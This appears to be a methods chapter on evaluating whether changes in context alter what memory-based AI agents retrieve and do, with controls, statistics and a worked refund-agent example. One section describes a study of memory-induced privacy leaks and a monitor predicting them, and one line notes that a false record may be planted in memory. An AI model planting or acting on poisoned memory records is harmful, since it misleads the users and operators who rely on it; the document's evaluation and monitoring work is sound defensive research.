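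A pair that retrieves the same set in both contexts can still serve as a control. The evaluator should count these pairs, because the share of pairs in which a change of context alters the retrieved set is also a result.

### Four controls

Each control changes one part of the refund case:

| Control | Refund example | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| A context change that leaves the retrieved set alone | Add "I also had to reset my login" to the parcel messages, and check that the search still returns notes 1 and 3. | If the agent holds more often, the message itself arouses suspicion. |
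| A replacement record of equal length and style | In B, replace note 2 with "Send all brochures to depot 14 until its spring sale closes." | If the agent still holds, the content of note 2 was not needed. |
| An empty store | Run both contexts with no notes. | If the agent holds, it can reach the right action without memory. |
| Exactly the needed records | Run both contexts with note 2 alone. | If the agent pays, finding note 2 is not enough to prevent the error. |

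The replacement record tests whether any extra text would have changed the action. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, a 2026 framework for auditing AI agents, gave six models a memory about a houseplant and measured which news outlets they cited. Overall, the memory made no detectable difference to any of five outcomes. However, one model, Fable, included right-leaning outlets 20 percentage points more often (*p* = 0.022, uncorrected for multiple tests). With six models and five outcomes, chance alone could produce a result or two like that, but it is a reason to run the control on each model instead of relying on an average.

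How unrelated the replacement should be depends on what the test case is meant to check. The brochure note tests whether the agent needs any record about holding refunds. The note "Hold all refunds on account 52 until its fraud review closes" tests whether the agent checks the account number. The same-website control passages that Chen and colleagues gave their web agents fall between these two in relatedness. The equal-length prompts of Poikarayil and colleagues and the reassigned memories of Dabas and colleagues serve the same purpose.

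The replacement should also go in the same place in the prompt. In a pilot by Yang and colleagues, moving an added memory to another position changed the answer in 8 of 12 cases. In their larger experiment, it changed whether the memory counted as helpful, harmful or neutral in 10% of cases. They also paired memories with randomly chosen questions, though they did not run a length-matched placebo. These memories corrected 11.8% of the answers that were wrong without them and spoiled 14.5% of those that were right. Some of the memories happened to contain the answer, so these figures are upper limits on the effect of irrelevant text.

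Swapping records could itself introduce a fault, such as a lost line break. *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026), a study of robots, checks for this by putting a robot's own saved memory back in place. The robot reproduced the saved actions exactly. The equivalent for the refund agent is to take note 2 out, put it back and confirm that the prompt matches the original character for character.

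The empty store is the simplest control, and it works well for questions that only a memory can answer. In *Know It, Act on It* (2026), four models answered fewer than 3% of 1,000 questions correctly without the conversation history. An empty store works less well for a decision with two options, because an agent without memory will often choose the right one by default. Emptying the store also removes note 1, so the refund agent might hold the payment only because nothing authorises it to pay.

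To avoid this, the evaluator can remove only note 2 and keep the others. Yang and colleagues similarly gave the model the same four unrelated records with and without the memory they were testing. An empty memory and a wrong one can reduce success by similar amounts. In *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026), erasing an agent's saved notes cut success by 14.1 percentage points, and replacing them with notes of equal length from another task cut it by 11.5.

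A control that supplies exactly the needed records shows how well the agent would do if retrieval were perfect. Shen and colleagues scored the values in each tool call with F1, which penalises both missing and wrong values. The agent scored 10.0 without retrieval, 30.7 with the best ordinary search and 53.8 with exactly the needed records. Better retrieval could help a lot, but even perfect retrieval would leave many errors. This control can also overstate what a repair would achieve. For the refund agent, note 2 alone is an easier prompt than notes 1 and 2 together because it leaves out the rule in favour of paying.

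### Synthetic and logged contexts

In a synthetic case, the evaluator controls every fact and knows the right action, but the messages may be tidier than those of real customers. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their automatically generated tasks may miss some of the complexity of real dialogue. Logged contexts contain the abbreviations and changes of subject that shift a search query, but they also contain private data, and the right action may be hard to establish afterwards. A logged context is also of limited use without a copy of the store from that moment, since later notes may have changed what the search returns.

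A compromise is to start from a real situation and change one fact. *MemHarness* made 2,000 such edits in July 2026, half in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, and half in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Each edit started with a situation from the agent's runs and a memory the agent had retrieved. GPT-5.1 then changed one fact in the situation so that the memory no longer applied, and described the change in one line.

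In one case, the agent has to heat a mug. The memory contains advice to search the countertops if there is no mug in the cupboards and drawers. Drawer 5 is empty in the original situation and contains a mug in the edited one. In another case, the memory contains advice to click "Buy Now" once the product meets all the requirements. The edit raises the price from $19.99 to $59.99, above the customer's limit of $50.

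MemHarness, the system under test, rewrites each retrieved memory to fit the situation or rejects it. In ALFWorld, it rejected 0.6% of the memories in the original situations and 6.4% after the edits. In WebShop, the figures were 72.1% and 78.8%. Both rates rose, as they should, but only by a small amount. The WebShop figures are also hard to interpret, because the researchers had chosen memories that were supposed to apply in the original situations, and MemHarness rejected most of them there too. It may have rejected too many usable memories, or many of the memories may not have applied. A human check of the edits would help show which, but *MemHarness* doesn't mention one.

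These probes would need two additions to test for retrieval-context shift. The first is to rerun retrieval after the edit. The researchers kept the retrieved memory fixed, but the agent writes its search queries from recent observations and might have retrieved something else. The second is to score the agent's action, because the researchers scored the rewritten advice instead. Scoring the action would also require the empty-store control, since an agent without any memory could avoid the $59.99 shirt by following the price limit in the task.

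### Templates and graded pressure

The false-memory study from September 2026, *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave*, uses templates instead of edited logs. There are 40 for arithmetic problems, 18 for code that depends on a particular software version and 11 for reasoning puzzles. Each begins with a memory of four worked examples that share a misleading feature. The researchers then change one factor in a new question. For the misleading features, they do this in two ways, which correspond to the two kinds of context pair:

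- **Keep the feature and change the task.** In the examples, a question about arriving somewhere always asks how many minutes are left, which requires a subtraction. The new question also mentions arriving but asks for the total travel time. The model should change its method.
- **Remove the feature and keep the task.** In the examples, the word "week" always goes with multiplying by seven. The new question says "from Monday through Sunday" instead. The model should keep its method.

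Each template has five levels. Level 0 is a natural question, and each higher level puts more emphasis on the misleading feature, for example by repeating it or referring to the earlier examples. An evaluator can see how much pressure it takes to produce an error. For the refund agent, level 0 might mention the parcel once, and level 4 might describe the delay at length and recall earlier refunds for late parcels. Stronger wording would make the search more likely to return note 1, but it would also put more pressure on the model directly, so each level needs its own crossed test.

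Grading the pressure is useful only if nothing else changes with it, and some of the published templates don't meet this condition. One question at the top level replaces "week" with "from Sunday back around to Sunday", which a reader could take to mean eight days, making 120 muffins a defensible answer instead of 105. Another set of templates changes the size of the numbers, from 21 × 40 at level 0 to 477 × 438 at level 4. The study used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which might get the larger product wrong whatever the memory contained.

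Rewordings in a same-action pair need the same check. Cao and colleagues found that about 95% of their automatic rewrites kept the original answer. Suppose an agent changes its action in 8% of such pairs, and in 5% of all the pairs it is correct to do so because the rewording changed the right action. Most of the apparent errors would then be correct behaviour. To guard against this, two people can separately write down the right action for each context, and the evaluator can drop the pairs they disagree on before running the agent.

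### Cases that have already failed

Incidents, such as last week's wrong payment on account 88, make good first test cases because they show that an error is possible. But the agent's failure rate on a suite built from incidents does not estimate how often it fails in use. The same is true of published suites built from hard cases, such as Li and colleagues' indirect questions and Dabas and colleagues' tool-drift scenarios. Shen and colleagues kept only requests that a model without memory had failed, which probably explains part of the low score they report without retrieval.

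Selecting pairs by their retrieved sets is less of a problem, because it doesn't depend on what the agent did, but it still changes what the error rate means. If an evaluator writes 200 context pairs, finds different sets in 50 and sees a wrong flip in 15 of those, the error rate is 30% of the pairs tested and 7.5% of the pairs written. Neither figure is the rate in use, because the evaluator wrote the pairs instead of sampling them from customers' messages. Estimating that rate requires a random sample of logged decisions, including the uneventful ones.

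Yang and colleagues also selected their cases without looking at any model's answers. They compared the text of each memory with the reference answer to decide which memories should help, and they report the resulting rates as conditional on this selection. Their method missed some useful memories. A model that chose memories without seeing the answers found 32 memory-question pairs that the first method had not selected, and on these pairs the memory raised accuracy from 15.6% to 50.0%.

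Selecting failures also makes later results look better than they are. Suppose the refund agent makes 1,000 decisions, each with a 4% chance of a wrong payment. About 40 go wrong, and the evaluator turns those into a test suite. If the developer reruns the suite without changing anything, only one or two of the 40 will fail, because the original failures were mostly bad luck. A useless repair would therefore seem to have removed over 95% of the errors. The effect is usually smaller in practice because real cases differ in how prone they are to failure, but the evaluator should still run each failed case several times before the repair and compare the repaired agent's results with those runs instead of with the original incidents.

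## Running the test and analysing the results

A context pair shows the effect of a change in context only if everything else stays the same and the evaluator knows how much the agent's behaviour varies by chance. This procedure takes care of both:

1. Copy the memory store and make the copy read-only.
2. Fix the versions of the language model, the embedding model and the search index.
3. Run the search in each context and log the query and every candidate record with its score and rank.
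4. Run the agent several times in each context without changing anything, and log the final prompt and the action each time.
5. Run the four conditions of the crossed test several times each.
6. Repeat some of those runs with the retrieved records in a random order.

It is best to mix the runs from steps 4 to 6 at random. If all the runs of context A come first and the provider updates its model before context B, the update will look like an effect of context.

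### Freezing the store and pinning the versions

The snapshot has to include everything the search reads. Under the scoring scheme from *Generative Agents*, each search resets the retrieved records' time of last use, so a snapshot that blocks new notes can still change. Restoring the snapshot before every run solves this. If the agent tries to save a note, the test software should accept it and discard it afterwards, because an error message would change the context. Some systems also learn which records to pick. *COUNTERMEM* (2026), which stores tested corrections for later tasks, keeps both the store and the learned selector fixed during testing.

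Versions matter because different embedding models return very different records. *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems* (Wang and Tallent, 2025) compared three embedding models searching the same 5,000 documents. On average, any two models shared only 43–54% of their top 50 results for a query. An unnoticed switch of embedding model could therefore change the retrieved records more than the change in context does.

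When the embeddings and random seeds were fixed, every index tested returned the same documents in the same order on all five runs. Adding about 2,000 documents to an index of about 8,000 displaced roughly a fifth of the original top 50 but didn't reorder the rest.

Pinning the language model helps less because, according to *ReasonBENCH* (2025), commercial providers seldom offer a random seed that guarantees the same output. The evaluator therefore still needs repeat runs.

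The log should include the final prompt because some search results may not reach the model. If note 2 is the last record and a length limit cuts it off, an evaluator who logs only the search will count it as retrieved even though the model never received it.

### The repeat-run baseline

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents on 500 software tasks, ten times in each of twelve set-ups. Within each set-up, the success rates of the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The variation remained even at temperature 0, where the model always chooses the most likely next token, because rounding and the way servers group requests can still change the output.

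Memory systems also vary between runs. *MemCode* (2026) reports six runs of one system at temperature 0, with scores that differed by up to 0.84 points, or 13 of 1,540 questions. More than 13 answers may have changed between runs, because newly correct and newly wrong answers offset each other in the total score. The repeat-run baseline therefore has to count changes case by case.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because doing so changes the behaviour under study. Suppose the refund agent chooses between paying and holding in a single token. If it pays 60% of the time at its normal temperature, it will always pay at temperature 0, and if it pays 45% of the time, it will never pay. A shift from 60% to 45% would therefore look like a complete reversal at temperature 0, while a shift from 90% to 60% would not show up.

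It is better to test the agent at the temperature it normally runs at and remove other sources of variation. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) does this with simulated tools that always return the same output for the same input, so any difference between runs comes from the model.

Noise is easy to mistake for an effect, as *CausalOdyssey* (2026) shows. In this system, several language-model agents help to identify rare diseases. Its developers reran it on 624 patients, removing one agent at a time. The removed agents all act after the system has ranked the possible diseases, so removing them could not affect the ranking. Yet the share of patients with the right disease in first place changed by up to 2.4 points, because the system ranked the diseases again in each rerun. The largest change was an increase after removing the agent that writes up the results, which could have been misread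 as evidence that this agent was harming the diagnosis.

How many repeats are worth running depends on the aim. For an average over many cases, Miller splits the variance into a part due to the choice of cases and a part due to chance within each case:

variance of the average = (variance between cases + variance within cases / *K*) / *n*

Here *n* is the number of cases and *K* is the number of runs per case. In an example where success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, using two runs per case instead of one cuts the variance by a third, and using four cuts it by half, but unlimited runs would cut it by only two-thirds. After a few runs per case, writing new cases helps more than adding runs. To learn about a single case, such as the payment rate in one cell of the refund table, the evaluator needs many more runs. A hundred runs are enough to estimate a rate near 50% to within about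 10 percentage points either way.

### Comparisons that are zero by construction

Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, asked whether an agent returns to its old behaviour when someone restores its original self-description but keeps its accumulated memory. In a pilot with two small models, Tallam compared each response with that of a control agent, which had the original description and no memory. On an embedding-based measure of distance, GPT-4o-mini's responses were 0.196 from the control's with the edited description and memory, and 0.149 after the original description was restored. This suggests that about 76% of the change remained (0.149/0.196).

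The control's own distance is zero only because the pilot compared each control response with itself. A second control run might well have differed from the first, and the other distances would include this ordinary variation too. If two control runs typically differed by 0.10 (an invented figure) and this variation simply added to the other distances, the change would be 0.096 with the edited description, and about half of that, 0.049, would remain after restoring the description.

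Tallam identifies a related problem in a planned follow-up, which adds a condition with the original description restored and the memory cleared. Because the model keeps nothing between calls, it receives exactly the same text in this condition as in the control. The follow-up includes a check that responses in this condition are closer to the control's than the edited agent's responses are. This check would pass almost automatically, whether or not memory affects the responses. Tallam keeps it for continuity but relies instead on comparing the restored agent with and without its memory.

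Two runs with identical input are still useful if both are fresh, because the difference between them gives the repeat-run baseline. Some test software saves responses and returns the saved one when a prompt repeats. An evaluator who leaves this on will measure a baseline of 0% and mistake every chance flip for an effect of context.

### The order of the records

In the refund case, note 1 comes first in context A's results and second in context B's. Swapping the two sets of results changes the order as well as the content, so the evaluator should check whether order alone can change the action.

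*ReplayLens* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used histories that list an agent's past actions and the score each one earned. One test swapped the scores between actions, and another moved each action and its score together to a new position. Swapping the scores changed the later decisions of hosted language models, including GPT-6 Astra, but moving the intact records did not. However, small recurrent networks, which read records one at a time, changed 54–80% of their decisions when the same records moved. An evaluator therefore can't assume that order is harmless in a new system, but can check with a few shuffled runs.

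The main estimate should still use the retriever's own order, because the agent receives notes in that order in normal use. If shuffling the same two notes changes the agent's action, part of the retrieval-mediated effect may come from a note's position, and a repair that only adds the missing note may not be enough.

### Agents that write their own queries

Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026), in *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, measured how much retrieval varies between identical runs when the model writes its own queries. They ran 739 questions ten times each through a working system that answers questions about software products. The system found the correct page at least once for 69.4% of the questions, but in all ten runs for only 50.9%. For almost a fifth of the questions, a single run could have been misleading about whether the system could find the page.

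Gupta and colleagues then took pairs of runs that gave different answers and found the first step where the runs diverged. In 43.9% of these pairs, the first difference was in the searches, most often in how many the system launched at once. In 18.0%, retrieval was the same and only the final text differed. The exact percentages depend on the similarity thresholds they used to decide when two queries counted as different.

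The refund test needs two changes for such an agent. First, the evaluator repeats the search in each context to measure how much the retrieved set varies by chance. If note 2 appears in 2 of 10 searches in context A and 9 of 10 in context B, the shift lowers its chance of retrieval by about 70 percentage points, and the remaining variation is chance. Second, the evaluator saves all ten retrieved sets from each context and draws one at random for each run of a swapped condition. When the model reads A's messages with B's records, note 2 will then be in the prompt in about nine of ten runs, as it would be in real use.

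### Tasks with several steps

In a longer task, each action affects what the agent sees and searches for next. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs of the same coding task at temperature 0 that were identical for the first 93 tokens. One then continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory and solved the task.

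The evaluator should therefore record both the first affected decision and the outcome of the whole task. The first affected decision is the first choice the agent makes after the two sides have retrieved different records. For the refund agent, this decision might be whether to check for holds before opening the payment form, and the outcome might be whether the money leaves the account. The crossed test applies most cleanly to the first affected decision.

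The two results can disagree because an agent may recover. *Bridging Static and Agentic RAG for Taiwanese Historical Question Answering* (2026) includes a case where an agent found an uninformative passage, put the missing date back into its query and found the right passage on its fourth search. In another, the agent stopped after two searches and wrongly added three transfers of silver together. Scoring only outcomes would count the first search in the first case as harmless. That may be reasonable for a history question, but a refund agent that pays on its first decision can't undo the payment by searching again.

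Later searches in a run also tend to resemble earlier ones, so they are not independent chances to find the missing record. *ITER* (2026) reports that, across 26,482 runs of a search agent, consecutive queries within a run had an average cosine similarity of 0.66, compared with 0.24 for queries from different runs. If an agent searches ten times and misses note 2 each time, the evaluator has one failed run, not ten independent failures.

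### An experiment that varied the store

*Remembering More, Risking More* (May 2026) follows much of this procedure but varies the memory instead of the context. It tests whether agents become less safe as they accumulate harmless memories.

Counting violations, such as leaks of private information, over time does not isolate the effect of memory, because the task can change over the same period. The researchers first tried this method with an email agent on 1,867 real emails from one mailbox at Enron, an energy company then heading for collapse. The running total rose for the agent with memory, but it also rose for an agent without any. A running total can never fall, and the emails were becoming more frequent and more sensitive.

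To separate the two, the researchers replayed the first part of a history, froze the memory so that the agent couldn't write to it, and gave the agent 40 test requests. They repeated this after every 200 interactions, using the same requests each time, and also ran each request without memory. They counted a violation as memory-induced only if a judge model found the reply with memory unsafe and the reply without memory safe, and the unsafe content could be traced to a retrieved record.

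The researchers tested eight memory designs on Enron mailboxes and two simulated offices, a medical practice and a university registrar. In most designs, the rate of memory-induced violations rose as the history grew. In the simulated offices, it reached about 30–50% for designs that search widely by meaning, but often stayed at 10–20% for one that keeps only recent messages. These rates aren't estimates of everyday risk, because they built one of their two sets of requests from cases that had already caused violations in a pilot.

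The rise could have come from the order of the history as well as its content. To test this, the researchers shuffled the history, first in blocks of 50 interactions and then one at a time. The upward trend remained after both shuffles, although the second substantially lowered the rate for a design that organises memories in a tree. So content was the main cause, and order mattered more for some designs than others.

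A test of retrieval-context shift reverses the experiment:

| | *Remembering More, Risking More* | Test of retrieval-context shift |
|---|---|---|
| Stays fixed | The test requests | The store and the task |
| Changes | The length of the history | The wording, recent messages, filters or other context |
| Runs without memory | Show which violations depend on memory | Show whether the new context changes the action by itself |
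| Shuffling | The order of the history | The order of the retrieved records |

An evaluator could also combine the two designs by running the same context pairs on snapshots with 500, 1,000 and 2,000 notes to see whether flips become more common as more records compete for the same places.

The reversed test should also include repeat runs. The published protocol compares one reply generated with memory to one generated without it. If an agent gave an unsafe reply 20% of the time regardless of memory, the reply with memory would be unsafe and the reply without it safe in 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of comparisons by chance. Tracing the unsafe content to a retrieved record rules out some of these cases, but repeat runs would show how many there are.

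### Checking the judge

The researchers checked the judge against human labels on 855 pairs of replies. For the memory-induced label, the two agreed 91% of the time:

| | Judge: memory-induced | Judge: not memory-induced |
|---|---|---|
| Human: memory-induced | 81 | 0 |
| Human: not memory-induced | 80 | 694 |

The judge caught every violation, but half of the violations it reported were false alarms. This is hard to see from its agreement with the human because most cases contain no violation. A judge that never reported a violation would have agreed with the human in 774 cases, only one fewer than the real judge. An evaluator should therefore report precision (the share of reported violations that are real) and recall (the share of real violations that the judge reports) as well as agreement.

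The judge's errors also exaggerated the effect of memory, because it wrongly flagged 16.5% of the safe replies written with memory (112 of 678) and 4.5% of those written without it (35 of 772). The researchers acknowledge that their rates are upper limits, but argue that the upward trend is real because the errors don't depend on the length of the history. That claim is less certain for errors in which the judge mistakes a user's own records for someone else's, since a longer history gives it more chances to do so.

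Another experiment in the same work used a program instead of the judge. The researchers planted unique fake credentials in the files of software-development agents, and the program checked whether the agents exposed them. The violation rate rose with the amount of memory in all seven combinations of model and platform, so it is unlikely that the whole trend is an artefact of the judge.

If a test needs a judge, the judge shouldn't know which condition each reply came from. *ConMem* (2026) takes this precaution when comparing replies with and without memory. Judging the same runs again shows how much the judge varies. When *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) judged identical runs repeatedly, the success rates had a standard deviation of 0.8–0.95 points, similar to the 0.7–1.2 points across fresh runs of the agents.

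### Predicting violations from the retrieved records

*Remembering More, Risking More* also describes a monitor that reads the request and the retrieved records and predicts violations before the agent replies. It uses signals such as whether a record concerns a different person from the request, similarity scores, and the ages of the records. It caught 97.0% of the labelled violations for the medical practice and 98.4% for the registrar.

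The monitor's F1 scores, which combine precision *P* and recall *Q*, were only 0.692 for the medical practice and 0.573 for the registrar. Since F1 = 2*PQ* / (*P* + *Q*), its precision was roughly 54% and 40% respectively. About half of its alarms were therefore false, so an operator who blocked every flagged reply would block many safe ones.

Even these figures depend on the judge, because the monitor was predicting the judge's labels. For the registrar, the human check confirmed only 29% of the judge's "memory-induced" labels, so some of the alarms counted as correct probably matched wrong labels.

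The monitor is useful when a harmful record, such as another patient's details, has entered the prompt. It is much less suited to the refund error in context A, where the problem is that note 2 is missing. To catch that error, a monitor would also need access to the records that were nearly retrieved.

### Overlap, flips and harm

Four measures summarise a set of context pairs. The first is the overlap between the two retrieved sets. Wang and Tallent use Jaccard similarity, the number of records in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

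overlap = |*R*<sub>A</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>B</sub>| / |*R*<sub>A</sub> ∪ *R*<sub>B</sub>|

The refund agent retrieves notes 1 and 3 in context A and notes 2 and 1 in context B. The two sets share one of three distinct notes, so their Jaccard similarity is 1/3. This measure ignores order. Wang and Tallent also use rank-biased overlap, which gives more weight to agreement near the top of the list. Neither measure shows whether the agent lost the needed record. If the agent retrieved notes 2 and 3 in context B instead, the Jaccard similarity would still be 1/3, but the hold in note 3 would stay in the prompt. The evaluator should therefore report separately how often the needed record drops out.

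The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the agent acts differently on the two sides. In same-action pairs with two possible actions, it is also the share in which the agent is right on one side and wrong on the other.

The excess over the repeat-run baseline is the flip rate minus the rate at which identical runs disagree. Xu and colleagues estimate it with two fresh runs per condition. They average the disagreement across the four pairs of runs from different conditions, then subtract the average across the two pairs from the same condition. Suppose the refund agent pays in both runs of A, but holds once and pays once in B. Two of the four cross-condition pairs disagree, which gives 0.5. One of the two same-condition pairs disagrees, which also gives 0.5, so the excess is zero.

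This measure is easy to misread. If the agent pays with probability *p* in one context and *q* in the other, the expected excess is

[*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)] − [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] = (*p* − *q*)²

When the payment rate changes by 80 points, from 90% to 10%, the excess is 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64. When it changes by 10 points, from 45% to 55%, the excess is only 0.01. The excess therefore detects large reversals well but can almost miss a small change that affects every customer.

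Net harm is the share of pairs in which the agent gets only the shifted version wrong, minus the share in which it gets only the original wrong. The evaluator has to decide in advance which version is the original and which is the shifted one. For example, the original could be a bare refund request, and the shifted version could be the same request after a long complaint about a parcel.

### Two hundred pairs

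Suppose an evaluator runs 200 same-action pairs, with one run per side for the main comparison, and gets these invented results:

| | Right after the shift | Wrong after the shift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before the shift | 140 | 34 | 174 |
| Wrong before the shift | 10 | 16 | 26 |
| Total | 150 | 50 | 200 |

The agent goes from right to wrong in 34 of the 200 pairs and from wrong to right in 10, so the flip rate is 44 / 200 = 22%. Repeat runs of identical cases flip 8% of the time, so the excess flip rate is 22 − 8 = 14 percentage points. Net harm is (34 − 10) / 200 = 12 percentage points, which matches the rise in the error rate from 13% to 25%.

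The two results differ because the excess counts changes in both directions, while they cancel out in net harm. If 22 pairs had changed from right to wrong and 22 from wrong to right, net harm would be zero and the excess would still be 14 points. Net harm needs no baseline subtraction because chance flips are equally likely in both directions.

McNemar's test checks whether a split of 34 to 10 could plausibly be due to chance. It ignores the 156 pairs in which the agent was right on both sides or wrong on both, since they favour neither side. The exact version, which *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses to compare a Yiddish language model with a general one, treats each of the other 44 pairs as a fair coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 34 to 10 is then about 0.0004.

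Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, a software library for such comparisons, uses the exact version for fewer than 25 flips and an approximation above that:

χ² = (|34 − 10| − 1)² / (34 + 10) = 529 / 44 ≈ 12.0

This gives *p* ≈ 0.0005, so both versions are below 0.001.

The evaluator also needs a confidence interval, because the *p*-value doesn't measure the size of the harm. Under Miller's method for paired results, each pair scores +1 if only the shifted side is wrong, −1 if only the original side is wrong and 0 otherwise. The average is 0.12 with a standard error of 0.032, which gives a 95% interval of about 6 to 18 percentage points. Treating the two sides as unrelated samples would raise the standard error to 0.039, because it ignores that some cases are hard in both contexts.

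### Whether retrieval caused the flips

The logs show that the retrieved set changed in 120 of the 200 pairs:

| | Pairs | Flips | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved set changed | 120 | 38 | 31.7% |
| Retrieved set stayed the same | 80 | 6 | 7.5% |

When the agent retrieved the same records for both members of a pair, it flipped about as often as in repeat runs. Almost all of the additional flips came from pairs in which the retrieved records differed, which suggests that the effect occurred through retrieval.

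However, the evaluator didn't assign the 120 pairs to the first row at random. A long, angry complaint is more likely to change the search results than a brief aside, and it puts more direct pressure on the model. So the pairs with changed records may contain the contexts that would have caused flips anyway. The 80 other pairs are also too few to rule out a direct effect, since the 95% interval around their flip rate runs from about 3% to 15%.

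*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) illustrates the same difficulty. When agents disagreed on a question, those that got it right had made 14 fewer searches on average. An agent may keep searching because it is failing, so this difference doesn't show that searching less improves answers.

The crossed test changes the records and the messages separately, so it can show which of them caused the flips. The evaluator should run it on all 120 pairs, not only the 38 that flipped. At a baseline flip rate of 8%, chance would produce about 10 flips, and many of these would disappear in any rerun, whichever records the model read.

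### Pairs that share a store

McNemar's test and the interval above assume that the 200 pairs are independent. They usually aren't, because realistic stores take work to write, so evaluators reuse each one for several pairs. If ten pairs depend on note 2 and the retriever handles that note badly, all ten may fail together.

Miller found that allowing for groups of related questions could make standard errors more than three times as large. The widening depends on the number of pairs per store, *m*, and on how similar the results within a store are, which the intraclass correlation *ρ* measures from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical):

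design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

The standard error is multiplied by the square root of the design effect. Suppose the 200 pairs come from 20 stores with ten pairs each. If *ρ* is 0.17, the cautious value Tallam used to widen intervals in *Layered Mutability*, the design effect is 2.53 and the interval for net harm widens from 6–18 points to about 2–22. If *ρ* is 0.3, the interval just includes zero, and the same 34 and 10 flips would be weak evidence despite the *p*-value below 0.001.

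Evaluators can avoid guessing *ρ* by repeatedly drawing 20 stores at random from the 20, with replacement, keeping each store's pairs together and recomputing net harm each time. Chandrahas's library supports this kind of resampling, and Xu and colleagues also resample whole histories instead of single decisions. Evaluators comparing several agents or repairs can use a mixed model, which treats the group of related cases as a source of random variation. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, shows that this gives the same answer as Miller's method when two language models are compared.

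If the evaluator runs each pair ten times, they should average the ten results into one before calculating the standard error, because repeat runs of a pair don't count as separate pairs. If all 200 pairs use a single store, the evaluator can't resample stores but can still group the pairs by the record they depend on. The result then applies only to that store.

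## Telling this error apart from other memory failures

An evaluator who builds context pairs already suspects a cause, but someone investigating an incident starts with only the wrong action. Suppose the refund agent has paid $120 on account 88 while the fraud review is still open. The late-parcel messages may have pushed note 2 out of the prompt. But the agent could also have paid because nobody told it about the hold, because a clean-up deleted the note, or because it read the note and ignored it.

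### Six questions about a wrong action

These questions trace the needed fact from its source to the agent's action. For each question, the table lists the log entry that shows the answer and a substitution that tests that answer. A substitution is a rerun in which the evaluator replaces one part of what the agent had.

| Question | Log entry | Substitution |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent ever store the fact? | The original message and the record the agent wrote from it | Put the original message in the prompt |
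| Did the store keep it? | Earlier versions of the record, merges and deletions | Restore the earlier version and rerun the search |
| Did the search return it in this context? | The ranked results, including those below the cut-off, and the final prompt | Put the stored record in the prompt |
| Would the search return it in another context? | The record's rank and score in both contexts | Give the model the other context's search results |
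| Did the agent use it? | The final prompt and the action | State the fact in one plain sentence |
| Was it still valid? | Dates and later records on the same matter | Replace the record with the current fact |

The agent may not have stored the fact because it never received it. Before attributing a missing characteristic to the memory system, Ma and colleagues check whether the task could have brought it up and whether the user revealed it. If the fraud team told only a human colleague about account 88, no memory system could have prevented the payment.

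A record can also exist but lack a critical detail, so *MemFail* checks the store both for any trace of the fact and for its critical details. In one case, a man called Thorne builds clockwork automatons only when his motivation is at least 8 out of 10. The retrieved memories mentioned the automatons and a motivation chart, but not the threshold. When asked about a day when his motivation was 5, the model said he might still do some small related task, but the correct answer was no. These checks require a copy of the whole store, because search results don't include records that the search missed.

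A later update can damage a good record. Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *MemDoctor*, point out that a merge can preserve a fact but put it in a longer record that the search no longer finds. They count this as an update failure because splitting the record again restores the right answer, although it looks like a retrieval failure in the search log. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *MemTrace*, found that updates in Mem0 sometimes changed a record's timestamp but not its content. A date filter could then exclude a record whose text is still correct.

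If the record was in the prompt, giving the agent the fact in a plain sentence shows whether it failed to extract the fact from the record or failed to apply it. The agent may also have followed a sound record that belonged to another task. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) distinguishes this error from errors caused by a faulty record, since the record needs no correction.

**Valid.** An agent can retrieve a record, follow it correctly and still be wrong because the record is outdated or false. If the company lowered the limit in note 1 from $200 to $100 last week, the old note would lead the agent to pay $120 in error even on an account with no hold. *MedCache* (2026) describes a clinical case in which the memory systems returned a real blood-clotting result from the right hospital stay, but a newer result had replaced it. Someone may also have planted a false record, so the log should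 show who or what wrote each record.

An evaluator who wrote the test case knows which fact the agent needed and can start by looking for it in the memory store. After a real incident, it may be easier to work backwards from the action, as *MemDoctor* does. Its diagnosing model isn't given the right answer, so it first lists the facts that seem necessary to answer the question. It then looks for them in the prompt, among lower-ranked records, and finally in earlier versions of the records.

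### Why the log is not enough

A log can be misleading about which stage caused an error. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, a record labels a photo of a wallflower as a frangipani. When the user later asks for frangipani photos, the agent retrieves this record, cites it and returns the wallflower photo. The search result looks relevant and the answer agrees with it, so only checking the original photo reveals the mistake.

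Language models also often fail to locate a fault by reading logs. Deng and colleagues collected 160 failures from four memory systems and had people mark the earliest operation whose correction would have fixed the answer. GPT-5.4 identified this operation in 18.75% of cases when it read the log as one long text, and in 46.25% when it could search the log. Substitutions are more reliable, but they need repeat runs and a control. When Jiang and colleagues planted known errors in memory, 267 answers became wrong, and restoring the planted fact corrected 209 of them. Another 55 were chance changes or also occurred after a harmless edit, so about a fifth of the wrong answers should not be blamed on the planted error.

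More than one stage can be at fault, and a series of substitutions shows how much each contributes. Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, measured accuracy three times: in normal use, with the correct stored record supplied, and with the original event supplied. The losses are then

retrieval loss = accuracy with the stored record − normal accuracy

writing loss = accuracy with the original event − accuracy with the stored record

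remaining loss = 1 − accuracy with the original event

In context A, replacing note 3 with note 2 raised the refund agent's rate of correct holds from 10% to 88%. If the fraud team's original message raised it to 95%, the retrieval loss would be 78 points, the writing loss 7 and the remaining loss 5. The writing loss includes any later damage to the record, and the remaining loss includes all the model's errors when it has the best available evidence.

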